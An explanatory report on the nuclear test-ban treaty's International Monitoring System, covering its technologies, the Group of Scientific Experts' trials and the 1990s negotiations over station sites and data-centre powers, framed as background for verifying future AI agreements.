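# The nuclear test ban's monitoring network, built before the treaty took effect, and what it implies for verifying AI agreements

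## What is the test-ban monitoring network, and why is its treaty not in force?

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. To check compliance, it provides for the International Monitoring System (IMS), a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, pressure waves in the atmosphere and radioactive traces in the air. More than 90 per cent of the facilities already work and send their data to an analysis centre in Vienna. The treaty is not in force, so it does not yet bind even the states that have ratified it.

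States join a treaty of this kind by signing it and later ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament. Ratification expresses their consent to be bound. The CTBT takes effect only when 44 specific states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. In the meantime, the Preparatory Commission, an interim body of all the states that have signed, builds and runs the network. The commission is usually called the CTBTO, after the initials of the permanent organisation it is preparing.

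### What the treaty bans

Article I, as reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bans each party from carrying out nuclear weapon tests or "any other nuclear explosion". Each party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and may not cause, encourage or take part in anyone else's. The words "any other" cover peaceful uses, such as digging canals or reservoirs with nuclear charges. Under Article VIII, a review conference held ten years after entry into force could agree by consensus to permit these peaceful uses and recommend an amendment.

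CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) explains that the ban applies in every environment and has no lower limit. A nuclear explosion equal to a few kilograms of TNT would violate it just as a megaton explosion would. The rule is simple but hard to verify, because every sensor has a level below which it records only noise. Robert Floyd, who heads the Preparatory Commission's staff, said in November 2026 that the network can detect an explosion of 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent anywhere in the world, better than its original design goal of 1,000 tonnes (interview published by Elena Chernenko in the Russian newspaper Kommersant as *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*). The Hiroshima bomb was about 15,000 tonnes. Floyd expects further improvement but said the network will never detect explosions close to zero, because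 it wasn't designed to. Below the network's limit, confidence that states are complying has to come from the other parts of the verification system.

### The parts of the verification system

Article IV lists four elements of the treaty's verification system: the IMS, consultation and clarification, on-site inspections, and confidence-building measures. The International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna collects, processes and distributes the stations' data. It is formally part of the organisation's secretariat, not a separate element. States may also use evidence from their own satellites and seismometers if they gather it lawfully.

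If the stations record something odd, a state with doubts can ask the state concerned for an explanation, directly or through the Executive Council, the 51-member governing body that the treaty will create. The state concerned has 48 hours to answer. Confidence-building measures are meant to make such questions rarer. They deal mostly with mining, because a large chemical blast can resemble a small nuclear one on a seismogram. The treaty asks states to report, voluntarily, any single chemical explosion of 300 tonnes or more, and to help calibrate the stations.

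If doubts remain, a state can request an on-site inspection. At least 30 of the Council's 51 members must vote for it, and inspectors may then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. They try to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place and gather facts that might help identify who carried it out. Seismic data have to come first, because the inspectors need a good location to choose the search area.

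None of this inspection machinery is available today, because the Executive Council cannot exist and states cannot request an inspection until the treaty enters into force. In the meantime, the Preparatory Commission can rehearse inspections. Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) describes an exercise in Namibia, due to end on 20 November 2026, for which the organisers brought in nearly 250 experts and some 150 tonnes of equipment to investigate an invented nuclear test. It was the third exercise on this scale in thirty years, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

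Work on the network began so early largely because Article IV of the treaty requires the verification regime to be capable of verifying compliance when the treaty enters into force. The network takes decades to install, so work had to start long before then. The interim body's legal powers to do that work come from a separate decision by the signatories.

### The four technologies

Three of the technologies record waves that an explosion sends through rock, water or air. The fourth looks for the radioactive products. CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* gives these planned numbers, spread over 89 host countries:

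| Facility | Planned number | What it records | Explosions it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic station | 50 | Ground waves, with continuous transmission | Underground |
| Auxiliary seismic station | 120 | Ground waves, with transmission on request | Underground |
| Hydroacoustic station | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean | Underwater |
| Infrasound station | 60 | Very low-frequency pressure waves in the air | Atmospheric |
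| Radionuclide station | 80 (40 of them also for noble gases) | Radioactive particles and gases in the air | Atmospheric, and others that leak |
| Radionuclide laboratory | 16 | Samples from the stations | Any that leave radioactive traces |

The network relies most on its seismic stations, because every state that has tested since 1996 has done so underground. A seismometer turns ground motion into a voltage. The first signals to arrive are body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior. P-waves squeeze and stretch the rock along their path, while S-waves shake it sideways and travel more slowly, so the delay between the two gives the distance to the source. Surface waves are slower still and help analysts work out depth and strength. Most of the work is telling explosions from earthquakes. According to CTBTO's *Seismic monitoring*, several thousand earthquakes above magnitude 4 happen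 every year. Many are far too deep to be nuclear tests. For shallow ones, analysts can compare the surface waves with the body waves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault, and the explosion typically produces weaker surface waves for the same strength of body wave.

About 60 per cent of the primary stations are to be arrays, sets of nine to 25 sensors spread over several kilometres or more. Analysts can compare the signal across sensors to find its direction and speed and to distinguish it from the background noise of wind, surf and traffic. Most auxiliary stations have a single sensor that measures ground motion in three directions. These stations are cheaper and less precise, and many existed before the treaty and needed only an upgrade.

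Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to cover the world's oceans because water carries sound so well. Natural Resources Canada's *IMS Hydroacoustic Network* attributes this to the SOFAR channel, a layer of the ocean in which sound travels great distances with very little loss of energy. Some of the stations use hydrophones, which are microphones suspended in the water. The rest, called T-phase stations, use seismometers on islands to record the vibration when a sound wave strikes the shore. CTBTO's *Hydroacoustic monitoring* adds that the data can help locate explosions near the surface or close to a coast, as well as deep ones.

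Infrasound is sound too low for humans to hear, here roughly 0.01 to 20 cycles a second. Air absorbs so little of it that it can cross continents. Natural Resources Canada's *IMS Infrasound Network* describes each station as four or more microbarometers, which measure tiny changes in air pressure, spread over one to nine square kilometres. The main problem is wind, so engineers surround each instrument with pipes that admit air at many points, which averages out the gusts. In December 2005, according to CTBTO's *Infrasound monitoring*, a station as far away as Freyung in Germany recorded the explosion of an oil depot near London.

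The three wave technologies can establish that something exploded, and where, but not that it was nuclear. Confirming that requires finding the products of fission, evidence that CTBTO's *Radionuclide monitoring* calls a "smoking gun". A radionuclide station forces air through a filter that catches over 85 per cent of the particles reaching it. Staff change the filter daily, let it cool for 24 hours, and then measure its radiation for another 24. If the result looks suspicious, one of the 16 laboratories analyses the sample independently.

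A well-buried explosion, however, releases no particles. Xenon may still escape, because it is a noble gas and hardly reacts with anything. Some of it can seep up through the rock and drift for thousands of kilometres. Noble gas systems are therefore planned for 40 of the 80 stations. They use charcoal to concentrate xenon from the air, then measure four radioactive forms of it. According to *Xenon-133 Coverage of Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, the designers aimed for the radionuclide network to have an estimated 90 per cent chance of detecting an explosion within ten days. This is slower than seismic detection, since seismic waves reach stations around the world within about ten minutes, and it depends on the wind. Reactors also release radioactive xenon, so a detection still needs interpretation.

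The data centre combines all this. Within hours of a suspected nuclear explosion, every signatory receives its time, place, depth and magnitude, with any radionuclide findings to follow, according to a July leaflet (CTBTO, 2026). Signatories also receive the raw data. The centre leaves it to the states to judge whether an explosion was nuclear, and they can run their own analysis and disagree.

### From magnitude to yield

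Seismologists express the size of an event as body-wave magnitude, written mb, which they calculate from the height and period of the P-wave after correcting for distance. The scale is logarithmic, so each additional unit means ground motion ten times as large. The conversion from magnitude to yield, the energy of the explosion, depends on the rock.

One common relation comes from Soviet tests in hard rock at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, where the old, cold crust and the mantle beneath it transmit seismic waves well. With the yield Y in kilotonnes (thousands of tonnes of TNT equivalent), it is approximately

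mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

One kilotonne, the network's design goal, then corresponds to magnitude 4.45, and Floyd's 500 tonnes to about 4.2. The same formula can also estimate yield from magnitude. CTBTO analysts measured a magnitude of 6.07 for North Korea's test of September 2017. Subtracting 4.45 leaves 1.62, and dividing that by 0.75 gives 2.16. The estimated yield is 10 to the power of 2.16, or about 145 kilotonnes.

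That estimate depends on the assumption that the North Korean site behaves like Semipalatinsk. Under the American test site in Nevada, the mantle is hotter and absorbs more of the wave, so the same yield produces a magnitude roughly 0.4 lower. With a Nevada correction, a magnitude of 6.07 would mean nearly 500 kilotonnes. The magnitude also depends on the depth of the test and the contact between the device and the rock. Firing the device in a large enough cavity can muffle the signal considerably, so the simple formula gives far too low a yield. A detection limit in tonnes therefore always depends on assumptions about where and how the test took place.

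### Forty-four ratifications, and no substitutes

Under Article XIV of the CTBT, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. Many other treaties require only a set number of ratifications, from any states. The negotiators listed the states that both formally participated in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, and appeared on International Atomic Energy Agency lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors.

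Each of the 44 states therefore has a veto, and the treaty provides no way around it. States that have ratified may hold conferences to discuss how to speed up ratification, but those conferences cannot waive the requirement. Parties cannot remove it by amendment either, because they can amend the treaty only after it has entered into force.

Thirty-five of the 44 have ratified. The missing nine fall into three groups:

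- India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed.
- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but never ratified.
- Russia signed, ratified in 2000, and withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

The US Senate rejected ratification in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, though the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that a later Senate could still reverse that result. Russia presented revoking its own ratification as a response to the American stalemate. President Vladimir Putin said the move would "mirror" the American position, as TRT World's *Putin's signature ends Russia's nuclear test ban treaty* reported, and his deputy foreign minister said that Moscow would resume testing only if Washington did so first. Russia did not withdraw its signature, and Floyd told Chernenko that it still operates the 32 IMS facilities on its territory and sends their data to Vienna.

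Elsewhere, support is nearly universal, with 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. The most recent are Tonga's, which signed and ratified on 7 July 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* gave the same totals in November 2026, and Floyd expected one more ratification by the end of the year or early in 2027. Such additions do not bring the treaty closer to entry into force. Six of the nine signatories without a ratification in place are Annex 2 states, and ratification by the other three would not change the legal position. The number of Annex 2 ratifications recently fell from 36 to 35. In a 2025 declaration published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, states meeting to promote the treaty regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the holdouts.

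Testing has nonetheless become rare. CTBTO counts ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before, and North Korea is the only country to have tested this century. These figures don't show how much of that restraint the treaty caused, and the restraint may not last. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and that President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of having already tested, which both deny. If the treaty were in force, a government could have responded to such an accusation by requesting an inspection. For now, it can consult the data from Vienna, which may not settle the question if the alleged explosion was small enough.

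The United States, Russia and China all belong to a commission that runs a working system for monitoring a ban that none of the three has accepted as binding treaty law. It is not obvious why states built the monitoring system first, or whether doing so has brought the ban closer to legal force or only made it easier for states to manage without a treaty in force. People who want a verifiable agreement on AI face a similar choice about what to build and when.

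## How was international monitoring tested before treaty negotiations began?

On 19 September 1957 the United States fired Rainier, a 1.7-kilotonne device, under the Nevada desert. It was the first nuclear explosion to leave all its radioactive products in the rock. If states could test without releasing anything that air filters could catch, verifying a ban would depend mostly on seismology, and nobody knew how well that would work. *The GSE Story* (Console 2025) recounts that the US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that seismometers had picked up Rainier no more than 400 kilometres away. After an outcry from scientists, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a single recording in Alaska. That recording showed many other signals of similar size within 24 hours, so the new figure was poorly supported too.

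### Control posts that nobody built

Scientific experts met in Geneva from 1 July 1958 to study how states could detect violations of a halt to testing. They agreed that explosions in the air, on the surface or in the oceans would be easy to detect, so the main difficulty was detecting underground explosions.

The British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 control posts, with 100 to 110 on the continents, 20 on large islands and 40 on small ones. Each post would have about ten seismic sensors. The experts expected the network to identify 90 per cent of the earthquakes as strong as a five-kilotonne explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the other 10 per cent on the ground. Soviet experts thought this would mean about 20 events a year, while American experts thought about 100. The difference mattered because each event could bring foreign inspectors onto a state's territory.

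Nobody built the 1958 system's monitoring posts. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests everywhere except underground, where verification was hardest. Console writes that, judging by later networks, the 1958 system would have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3 rather than 4. If the hard-rock formula holds for such small events, those magnitudes correspond to about 12 and 250 tonnes of TNT.

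Several of the conference's ideas lasted much longer than its plan. The Norwegian seismologist Ringdal (1987) lists a uniform global network of sensitive stations, efficient data exchange, and seismic arrays. The experts also foresaw that a state might try to hide an explosion by setting it off just after an earthquake.

### From occasional meetings to a standing group

Experts continued to meet at the Geneva disarmament conference until 1973. In 1969, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published a study by seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers. The seismologists considered explosions of ten kilotonnes or more easy to detect anywhere and those of one to ten kilotonnes detectable in most regions. They thought smaller explosions were difficult to detect, especially if the tester muffled them. They suggested a network of 50 to 100 good stations, close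 to what the treaty later prescribed for continuous seismic monitoring.

By 1969 the scientists had a rough answer, but states had not designed or tried anything together. At the last of the expert meetings, in July 1973, delegations from Sweden, the United States, Canada, Japan and Italy submitted papers, most of them on domestic research. Two young researchers from the Swedish defence research establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left convinced that ad hoc meetings would not lead to anything concrete. Choosing stations and agreeing on a common message format takes years, and it helps if the same people return to the same agenda. Dahlman and Israelsson wanted a permanent group under the conference, with a clear mandate from governments.

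Sweden submitted a paper on cooperative monitoring in March 1976, and on 22 July the conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE). Its task was to specify three things:

- a global network of seismic stations, chosen from those that existed or that states already planned;
- the links for exchanging data promptly between the stations and data centres;
- the facilities, procedures and costs of the centres that would detect, locate and identify seismic events.

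Twenty-seven countries took part in at least one of the first four sessions. The Soviet Union missed the first, in August 1976, but joined within a year. India and Pakistan also sent experts, although neither has signed the treaty.

### Measurements first, waveforms on request

The group delivered its basic design in March 1978. More than 50 observatories would supply two kinds of data. Level I data were measurements an analyst took from a seismogram, such as a signal's arrival time, amplitude and frequency. A typical station would report ten or more signals a day. Level II data were mainly waveforms, the full record of how the ground moved. They were many orders of magnitude larger, so stations would send them only on request, for events of particular interest.

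The division existed because the telex line carried only about 80 bits a second. In the early trials, analysts read each day's seismograms by eye, and a national centre put their measurements into a standard bulletin. The bulletins then travelled over the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) network, which weather services use to exchange observations. International data centres would match arrival times from different stations to work out where and when an event happened. This was cheap, but a centre that received only Level I data had to trust the analyst's reading because it had no waveform to check.

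The group also had to find out which stations performed well. Husebye and Ringdal (1978) describe a study of how well nearly 500 stations around the world could detect events. The group ran small data exchanges over the weather network in 1980 and 1981, and the WMO approved regular use of the network from December 1983.

### GSETT-1: a quarter of the messages went missing

The group's first large technical test, GSETT-1, covered data from 15 October to 14 December 1984. According to the Group of Scientific Experts' *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), 75 stations in 37 countries supplied Level I data. Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each ran an experimental data centre. The test was meant to try out procedures rather than measure how small an explosion the network could detect. The stations were also spread too unevenly over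 the globe to test detection well.

Participants exchanged almost 4,000 messages over the weather network: about 2,400 original data messages, 700 retransmissions, 400 event bulletins and various requests. Only 74 per cent of the data messages reached the data centres at the first attempt, rising to 83 per cent after the centres requested the missing ones. Rates differed widely between regions. Europe's was 96 per cent and Peru's was 40 per cent, though Peru sent only 33 messages.

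Most of the losses probably had organisational causes. Some states announced their participation too late or used the wrong message headers. Telecommunications operators still split long messages into pages out of habit, which disrupted the automatic receivers. Nobody relayed data messages between Melbourne and Wellington, because the Australian and New Zealand authorities feared that seismic messages would interfere with the weather reports. In many places, staff still typed the messages by hand or fed them in on punched tape, and about 5 per cent of messages arrived with garbled characters or format errors.

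One analyst could usually handle a station's readings in an eight-hour day, but not when the station recorded many events. Some stations recorded hundreds of quarry blasts, and Scott Base in Antarctica recorded 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus. Some participants couldn't always tell a small local earthquake from an industrial explosion. Only 15 of the 75 stations attempted the full set of measurements. But stations reported most of their readings within a day, which the group regarded as a real success.

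Peter McGregor, the Australian who coordinated the test, used weekly reports from the participating countries to find bottlenecks, and cleared some of them by telex while it was still running. These reports had not been part of the plan, and the group recommended making them compulsory. It also recommended allowing at least six weeks to set up the links instead of two, giving the WMO three months' notice, and cutting duplicate messages, which had increased traffic by about 30 per cent. Most stations still took their measurements from analogue records, and the group's main recommendation for them was to record digitally and continuously, to agreed standards.

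### GSETT-2: waveforms, and four data centres

In August 1986, a Soviet paper proposed exchanging Level II data. The following year, the Group of Scientific Experts agreed to a large-scale test of exchanging and analysing both levels of data. This time, participants first ran a communications trial, in October and November 1990, which the group found useful for sorting out practical problems.

GSETT-2 followed in 1991, with data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. High-speed connections, including satellite links, now carried waveforms. Console puts the traffic at 3.1 megabytes a day. That is more than all the original data messages of the 1984 test, which averaged 1,100 characters each and totalled about 2.6 million characters in two months.

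With several centres, neither superpower had to depend on an analysis made in the other's capital. But the group had run into problems with this arrangement in 1984. The three centres had asked for missing messages independently, so stations often had to send the same data more than once. The centres also had to consult one another to reconcile their lists of events, because even centres that use the same procedures can reach different results if one has received a message that the other has not.

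By March 1994, the Group of Scientific Experts wanted a network designed to monitor a test ban, rather than a selection of whatever observatories states had to offer. Its report to the committee negotiating the ban proposed a single international data centre that would receive data from about 50 primary stations and 100 to 150 auxiliary ones (Group of Scientific Experts, 1994).

### GSETT-3: a prototype alongside the talks

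When negotiations opened in January 1994, the group had been at work for about 17 years and had finished two of its three large tests. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna of the Norwegian seismological institute where they worked, gives "almost 20 years" for the period before the talks, but that is closer to the time until the talks ended. Preparations for the third test, GSETT-3, were under way by 1993, but full operation began only on 1 January 1995, so the diplomats were negotiating a verification system while the scientists were running a trial version of it.

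The trial version was smaller than planned. The group's August 1994 plan, which Console reports, had 58 "alpha" stations, the later primary type, and 93 "beta" stations, the auxiliary type. The numbers that took part come from the Group of Scientific Experts' *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996):

| Seismic stations | Primary type | Auxiliary type |
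|---|---|---|
| Planned in August 1994 | 58 | 93 |
| Took part by August 1996 | 43 | 90 |
| In operation in August 1996 and on the draft treaty's list | 32 of 50 | 38 of 120 |

These stations were in 49 countries. Other countries helped in different ways, such as by providing data from their national networks, which brought the number of participating countries to 60. Few of the auxiliary stations made the treaty's list because North America, Europe and Australia had supplied more than the system needed. Those stations had been available and useful for practice, but the negotiators wanted more even coverage.

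The prototype data centre in Arlington received data from the primary stations continuously, mostly through national data centres. Its software picked out signals and drew up a first list of events, then fetched data from the auxiliary stations most likely to improve each location. Analysts reviewed and corrected the results and issued the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The group concluded that a single centre of this size could do this work and that human review would always be necessary.

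Many of the problems were mundane. The group considered 99 per cent of the expected data from each primary station a reasonable target, but only France and Japan stayed above it for any length of time. Most losses occurred at the stations, through power cuts, lightning or broken equipment. Most national data centres kept office hours, and when a station failed in the evening, staff in Arlington sometimes struggled to reach anyone. Of the 34 countries that promised bulletins from their national networks, 23 had sent any by the summer of 1996.

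Communications were expensive as well. Participants had arranged their links one by one, and a continuous international link cost an average of $100,000 a year, though prices varied in ways that had little to do with distance or the volume of data. Sending data over ordinary telephone lines cost some auxiliary stations more than $5,000 a month. More than 50 others answered requests by automated email, which worked well and cost almost nothing, but the group doubted that the internet of 1996 was secure and reliable enough for a treaty.

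To address these problems, the group recommended a single communications design for the whole network, with backup equipment, spare parts close at hand, and staff on call at the national centres. It warned that these measures would raise costs. It also recommended authenticating data with what was in effect a digital signature, so that users could tell if someone had altered them. A field trial had shown that such a system could reveal tampering with the data or the sensor. Estimates of depth and magnitude still needed work, and detection was much better in some regions than in others.

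### The handover to Vienna

The group held its last meeting in August 1996, but its prototype kept running until February 2000. By then the Arlington centre had received data from more than 200 facilities, including hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide ones. The staff practised mainly on earthquakes, and the centre's reviewed bulletins contained 99,212 events, or about 50 a day.

The switch was gradual. From 1996 the group withdrew stations that were not on the treaty's list and urged countries with listed stations to join. The Arlington centre transferred its software to Vienna in a series of releases, the last of them early in 2002, two years after the centre had stopped operating. Scientists from many countries had worked in Arlington as visitors, and many of those trained there later supported the work in Vienna. Console calls the transition "smooth and orderly". He is not a neutral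 source, since he had been in the group from its early days, but the overlap in stations, software and staff makes his description plausible.

### Why it worked, according to the people who ran it

Most accounts of the group come from its own members. Dahlman chaired it from 1983, and Ringdal was its scientific secretary for all twenty years. They and their colleagues credit its success to long mandates, a formal tie to the diplomats in Geneva, and scientific institutions that brought funding from their own governments. The group's official reports are a useful check on these accounts because members wrote them at the time, needed consensus on the main text, and recorded the failures in detail.

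The conference asked the group for a report in 1976, then renewed its task in May 1978 and again in August 1979. The third mandate was the first long one. It was still in force in 1986 and covered the period of the large tests, so the group could plan, carry out and evaluate a worldwide test without first needing a new political decision.

The tie to diplomats mattered in practical ways. The conference invited the WMO to cooperate, and the WMO later opened its network to regular use. Ringdal and colleagues report that in 1985 NORSAR held a workshop in Norway for the whole disarmament conference, where 84 participants from 41 countries could see the seismic equipment at work. It's harder to know how much such visits changed anyone's position.

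The evidence on national funding is more mixed. Under a 1968 agreement, the United States paid for a seismic array 110 kilometres across in south-eastern Norway, well placed to record Soviet tests. After the Americans cut its size in 1976, Norwegian and American scientists developed a much smaller array, which opened in 1985 and became a model for stations in other countries. No committee in Geneva had the money for research like that. But national funding also limited the tests to the stations that states offered, which left large gaps in coverage, and some national centres could not afford to improve their stations or links.

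Outside assessments of the group are scarce. VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification, largely agrees with the group's members in *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017). It argues that the group kept the idea of a test ban alive when governments had little or no interest in one. But VERTIC relied partly on Dahlman, received money from Norway's foreign ministry, and was exploring whether to set up a similar group for nuclear disarmament. It also overstates when it calls the group the only ongoing multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the Cold War, because the same Geneva conference spent much of the 1980s negotiating a ban on chemical weapons.

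These accounts more easily support the claim that governments, when they were ready to negotiate, had a tested design to work from and experts who had already made most of the mistakes than the claim that the group brought about the negotiations, which none of them shows. Ringdal and colleagues write of a window of political opportunity, which seismologists did not create. Ringdal (1996) considered seismic monitoring the best developed of the treaty's four technologies, largely because of the group's work. A rough comparison with the other three suggests that states did not need two decades of trials to agree on a technology, since those three entered the treaty without a comparable series of joint tests. However, the other three did benefit from a data system that the seismologists had already built and that could take in their data too.

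## How were the four technologies and the station sites chosen?

The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating the treaty in January 1994. It worked by consensus, so any of its 38 members could block the text. Delegates collected their proposals in a "rolling text", with brackets around any disputed wording. By the end of 1995, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), this draft had 97 pages and more than 1,200 pairs of brackets. Delegates had largely agreed on where the seismic, radionuclide and hydroacoustic monitoring stations would go, but were still far apart on inspections and entry into force.

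Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, calls the design of the network the most genuinely multilateral part of the talks. She counts only three major disputes over it, each between one nuclear power and most of the other delegations. China wanted satellites, the United States wanted a data centre that did little interpretation, and Russia wanted extra stations near the test sites. Johnson followed the talks from Geneva and also wrote the Acronym Institute's reports, so the book and the reports are not independent sources. She later interviewed several of the chief negotiators. She had also campaigned for a test ban at Greenpeace, and her impatience with the entry-into-force rule reflects that.

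### What size of explosion to design for

Wolfgang Hoffmann, the German ambassador who first chaired the verification talks, asked delegations what they wanted to verify and how much it should cost. Most of those who replied wanted the four technologies that are now in the treaty. The experts still compared these with three others: optical sensors on the ground, satellites, and ground-based detectors for the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion.

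Peter Marshall, a British seismologist, coordinated much of this work. He came from the verification branch of Britain's nuclear weapons establishment and had belonged to the Group of Scientific Experts since 1976. His experts gave delegates six possible networks: four designed to detect an explosion of one kilotonne, one for five kilotonnes and one for 100 tonnes. Detecting smaller explosions was expensive because it required more stations. The five-kilotonne network needed about 25 primary seismic stations, while the 100-tonne network needed at least 150, along with more sensors of other kinds. By the hard-rock formula, five kilotonnes corresponds to a magnitude of about 5.0 and 100 tonnes to about 3.7.

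Delegates chose one kilotonne as the explosion size the network should be designed to detect. Some worried that the nuclear powers would treat this figure as permission to test below it. Marshall answered that it was only a practical basis for designing an affordable network. The experts expected the four technologies together to detect much smaller explosions, and a state planning a secret test could not be sure how small the explosion had to be to escape detection.

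Public cost estimates were rough. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reported during the talks that the treaty's organisation might cost $100 million to set up and $60–80 million a year to run. It also noted that NATO countries wholly or partly owned most of the facilities involved.

### How large each network should be

| Part of the network | What experts proposed or considered | What the treaty lists |
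|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | About 50 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 100 to 150 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 16 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | About 60 | 60 |
| Radionuclide stations | 70 to 80 | 80 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 5 to 10 | 16 |

The negotiators took the seismic figures from a March 1994 proposal by the Group of Scientific Experts, which they hardly changed. Primary stations had to be in the right places, even if that meant building new ones. The negotiators could afford 120 auxiliary stations because most already existed and the host states would pay much of the cost.

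Cost had more influence on the hydroacoustic network. Delegates first favoured 16 stations: four each for the Atlantic, Indian and Pacific oceans, one south of Africa, and three auxiliary stations that could help locate events or replace a failed station. They cut the number to 11 because of the expense. Six use hydrophones, and the other five are T-phase stations on land.

For radionuclides, experts from two delegations studied how wind and terrain would spread the debris of an explosion. They aimed for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a one-kilotonne explosion within 14 days. (Some later accounts give ten days, a figure that Johnson links to noble gas measurements in particular.)

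Russia considered a full network of ground stations wasteful, since violations would be rare and the stations would have to run forever. It proposed fewer stations and three specially equipped aircraft, which could fly to the area of a suspicious event and sample the air at several heights. Other delegations asked who would own, equip and fly the aircraft, and on what terms they could be sent out.

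China disagreed with everyone else in the radionuclide expert group about noble gases. The majority argued that detecting these gases would help settle doubtful cases early and help detect tests whose seismic signal had been muffled. Chinese experts replied that the benefit was hard to judge, that the cost was considerable, and that the sensors would have to be very close to an underground or underwater explosion to help. They were willing to let inspectors look for noble gases on site, and suggested further study before deciding on permanent equipment.

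In the final bargaining, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, who chaired the talks in 1996, proposed noble gas systems at 40 stations in his draft, and China accepted. Johnson reports no calculation behind the number, which looks like a political midpoint because it is half the stations.

### Why satellites and pulse detectors were left out

China worried about the cost of noble gas equipment, but it also proposed a satellite network that all the parties would fund. It argued that satellites were essential for detecting explosions in space or at high altitude, and useful for watching possible test sites on the ground. Only Pakistan supported the proposal. Most delegations considered satellites far too expensive and expected the treaty organisation to get any satellite information it needed from national or commercial operators.

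China's proposal for about 60 electromagnetic-pulse detectors interested more delegations, because the detectors were relatively cheap and could locate an explosion in the atmosphere quickly and precisely. However, lightning also produces electromagnetic pulses. China thought software could tell lightning from a nuclear explosion, but other experts doubted it, and the negotiators left the detectors out.

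In 1995 the Acronym Institute described China as wanting "gold-plated international verification". China's positions make more sense alongside its objection to other states' intelligence, since an international satellite system would have given every party some of the information that only a few governments could collect themselves. China and Pakistan had opposed infrasound, which they thought less effective than satellites and pulse detectors, but they dropped their objection once China gave up on satellites.

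In Article IV of the treaty, the parties undertake to examine the potential of electromagnetic-pulse and satellite monitoring, which were not chosen for the network. Russia had wanted to go further, starting with a modest system and adding new methods over time, but France, Britain and the United States opposed this as an open-ended commitment.

### Moving stations closer to the test sites

Seismologists would want sites with quiet ground and good rock, spread evenly around the globe, but the negotiators also needed governments willing to host them. Some governments disliked the expense of a station or did not want one near a sensitive facility, while others wanted one because it would bring their scientists into international research. Marshall settled most of these cases by explaining to delegates what each technical choice would mean for them.

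In January 1996, when the network seemed almost finished, Russia asked for four more seismic and radionuclide stations close to the nuclear powers' main test sites. Its ambassador, Grigori Berdennikov, said that the planned network would monitor the Russian site at Novaya Zemlya more closely than the American one in Nevada. Russian officials later told Johnson that Russia made the request because France and the United States had decided in August 1995 to support a ban with no lower limit. Until then, the nuclear powers had been discussing permitted yields ranging from a few kilograms to hundreds of tonnes. A network designed to detect explosions of one kilotonne gave Russia little assurance that very small tests would be detected at sites that were ready for use.

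This was a reasonable technical argument, but China objected that its own site, Lop Nor, was already watched more closely than the global average and that verification had to treat all states equally. The United States then negotiated with each of them. The negotiators moved a planned seismic station from California to Nevada and agreed to upgrade a station in Kazakhstan and move it closer to the Chinese border and Lop Nor, which didn't require China's explicit consent. In return, Russia dropped its proposal for aircraft. It also stopped asking for extra stations in the Pacific, because France was closing its test site there.

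### Should the data centre interpret what it finds?

Few delegations wanted the International Data Centre to declare that a state had broken the treaty. Some developing countries would have liked it to be explicit about violations, but most delegations thought that was a political judgement for states to make. The main disagreement was over how much analysis states would receive before making it.

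The United States, which ran the prototype centre in Arlington, wanted the centre to process the data, list the events it detected and send out the results. The Group of 21, a bloc of non-aligned countries, wanted the centre to do at least a preliminary sorting as well, so that governments could set aside events that were clearly natural. Few of the Group's members could analyse so much data on their own.

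In February 1996 Ralph Alewine, the American who coordinated this part of the talks, circulated three options and presented the one closest to his government's position as the cheapest. It was cheapest for the organisation, but other negotiators pointed out that it would be the most expensive for any state that wanted to take a full part in decisions, because each would have to pay for its own analysts. Germany was the first Western ally to side openly with the developing countries. In May, delegates agreed that the centre would screen events by standard criteria, apply extra filters at a state's request, and offer technical help.

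Ringdal and colleagues contrast this arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, where the staff make such assessments. States that monitor the test ban must keep enough expertise at home to draw their own conclusions. The compromise of 1996 only made that easier.

### Could states use their own intelligence?

The United States wanted states to be able to request an inspection based on any information they had. It often cited Iraq's advanced nuclear programme, discovered in 1991, as proof that international monitoring was not enough. The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, with the Senate's later vote in mind, said his government could not accept a treaty without this right. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude national intelligence altogether. Both said they had been victims of false American intelligence, and many non-aligned states shared their concern that a few rich countries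 would decide who came under suspicion.

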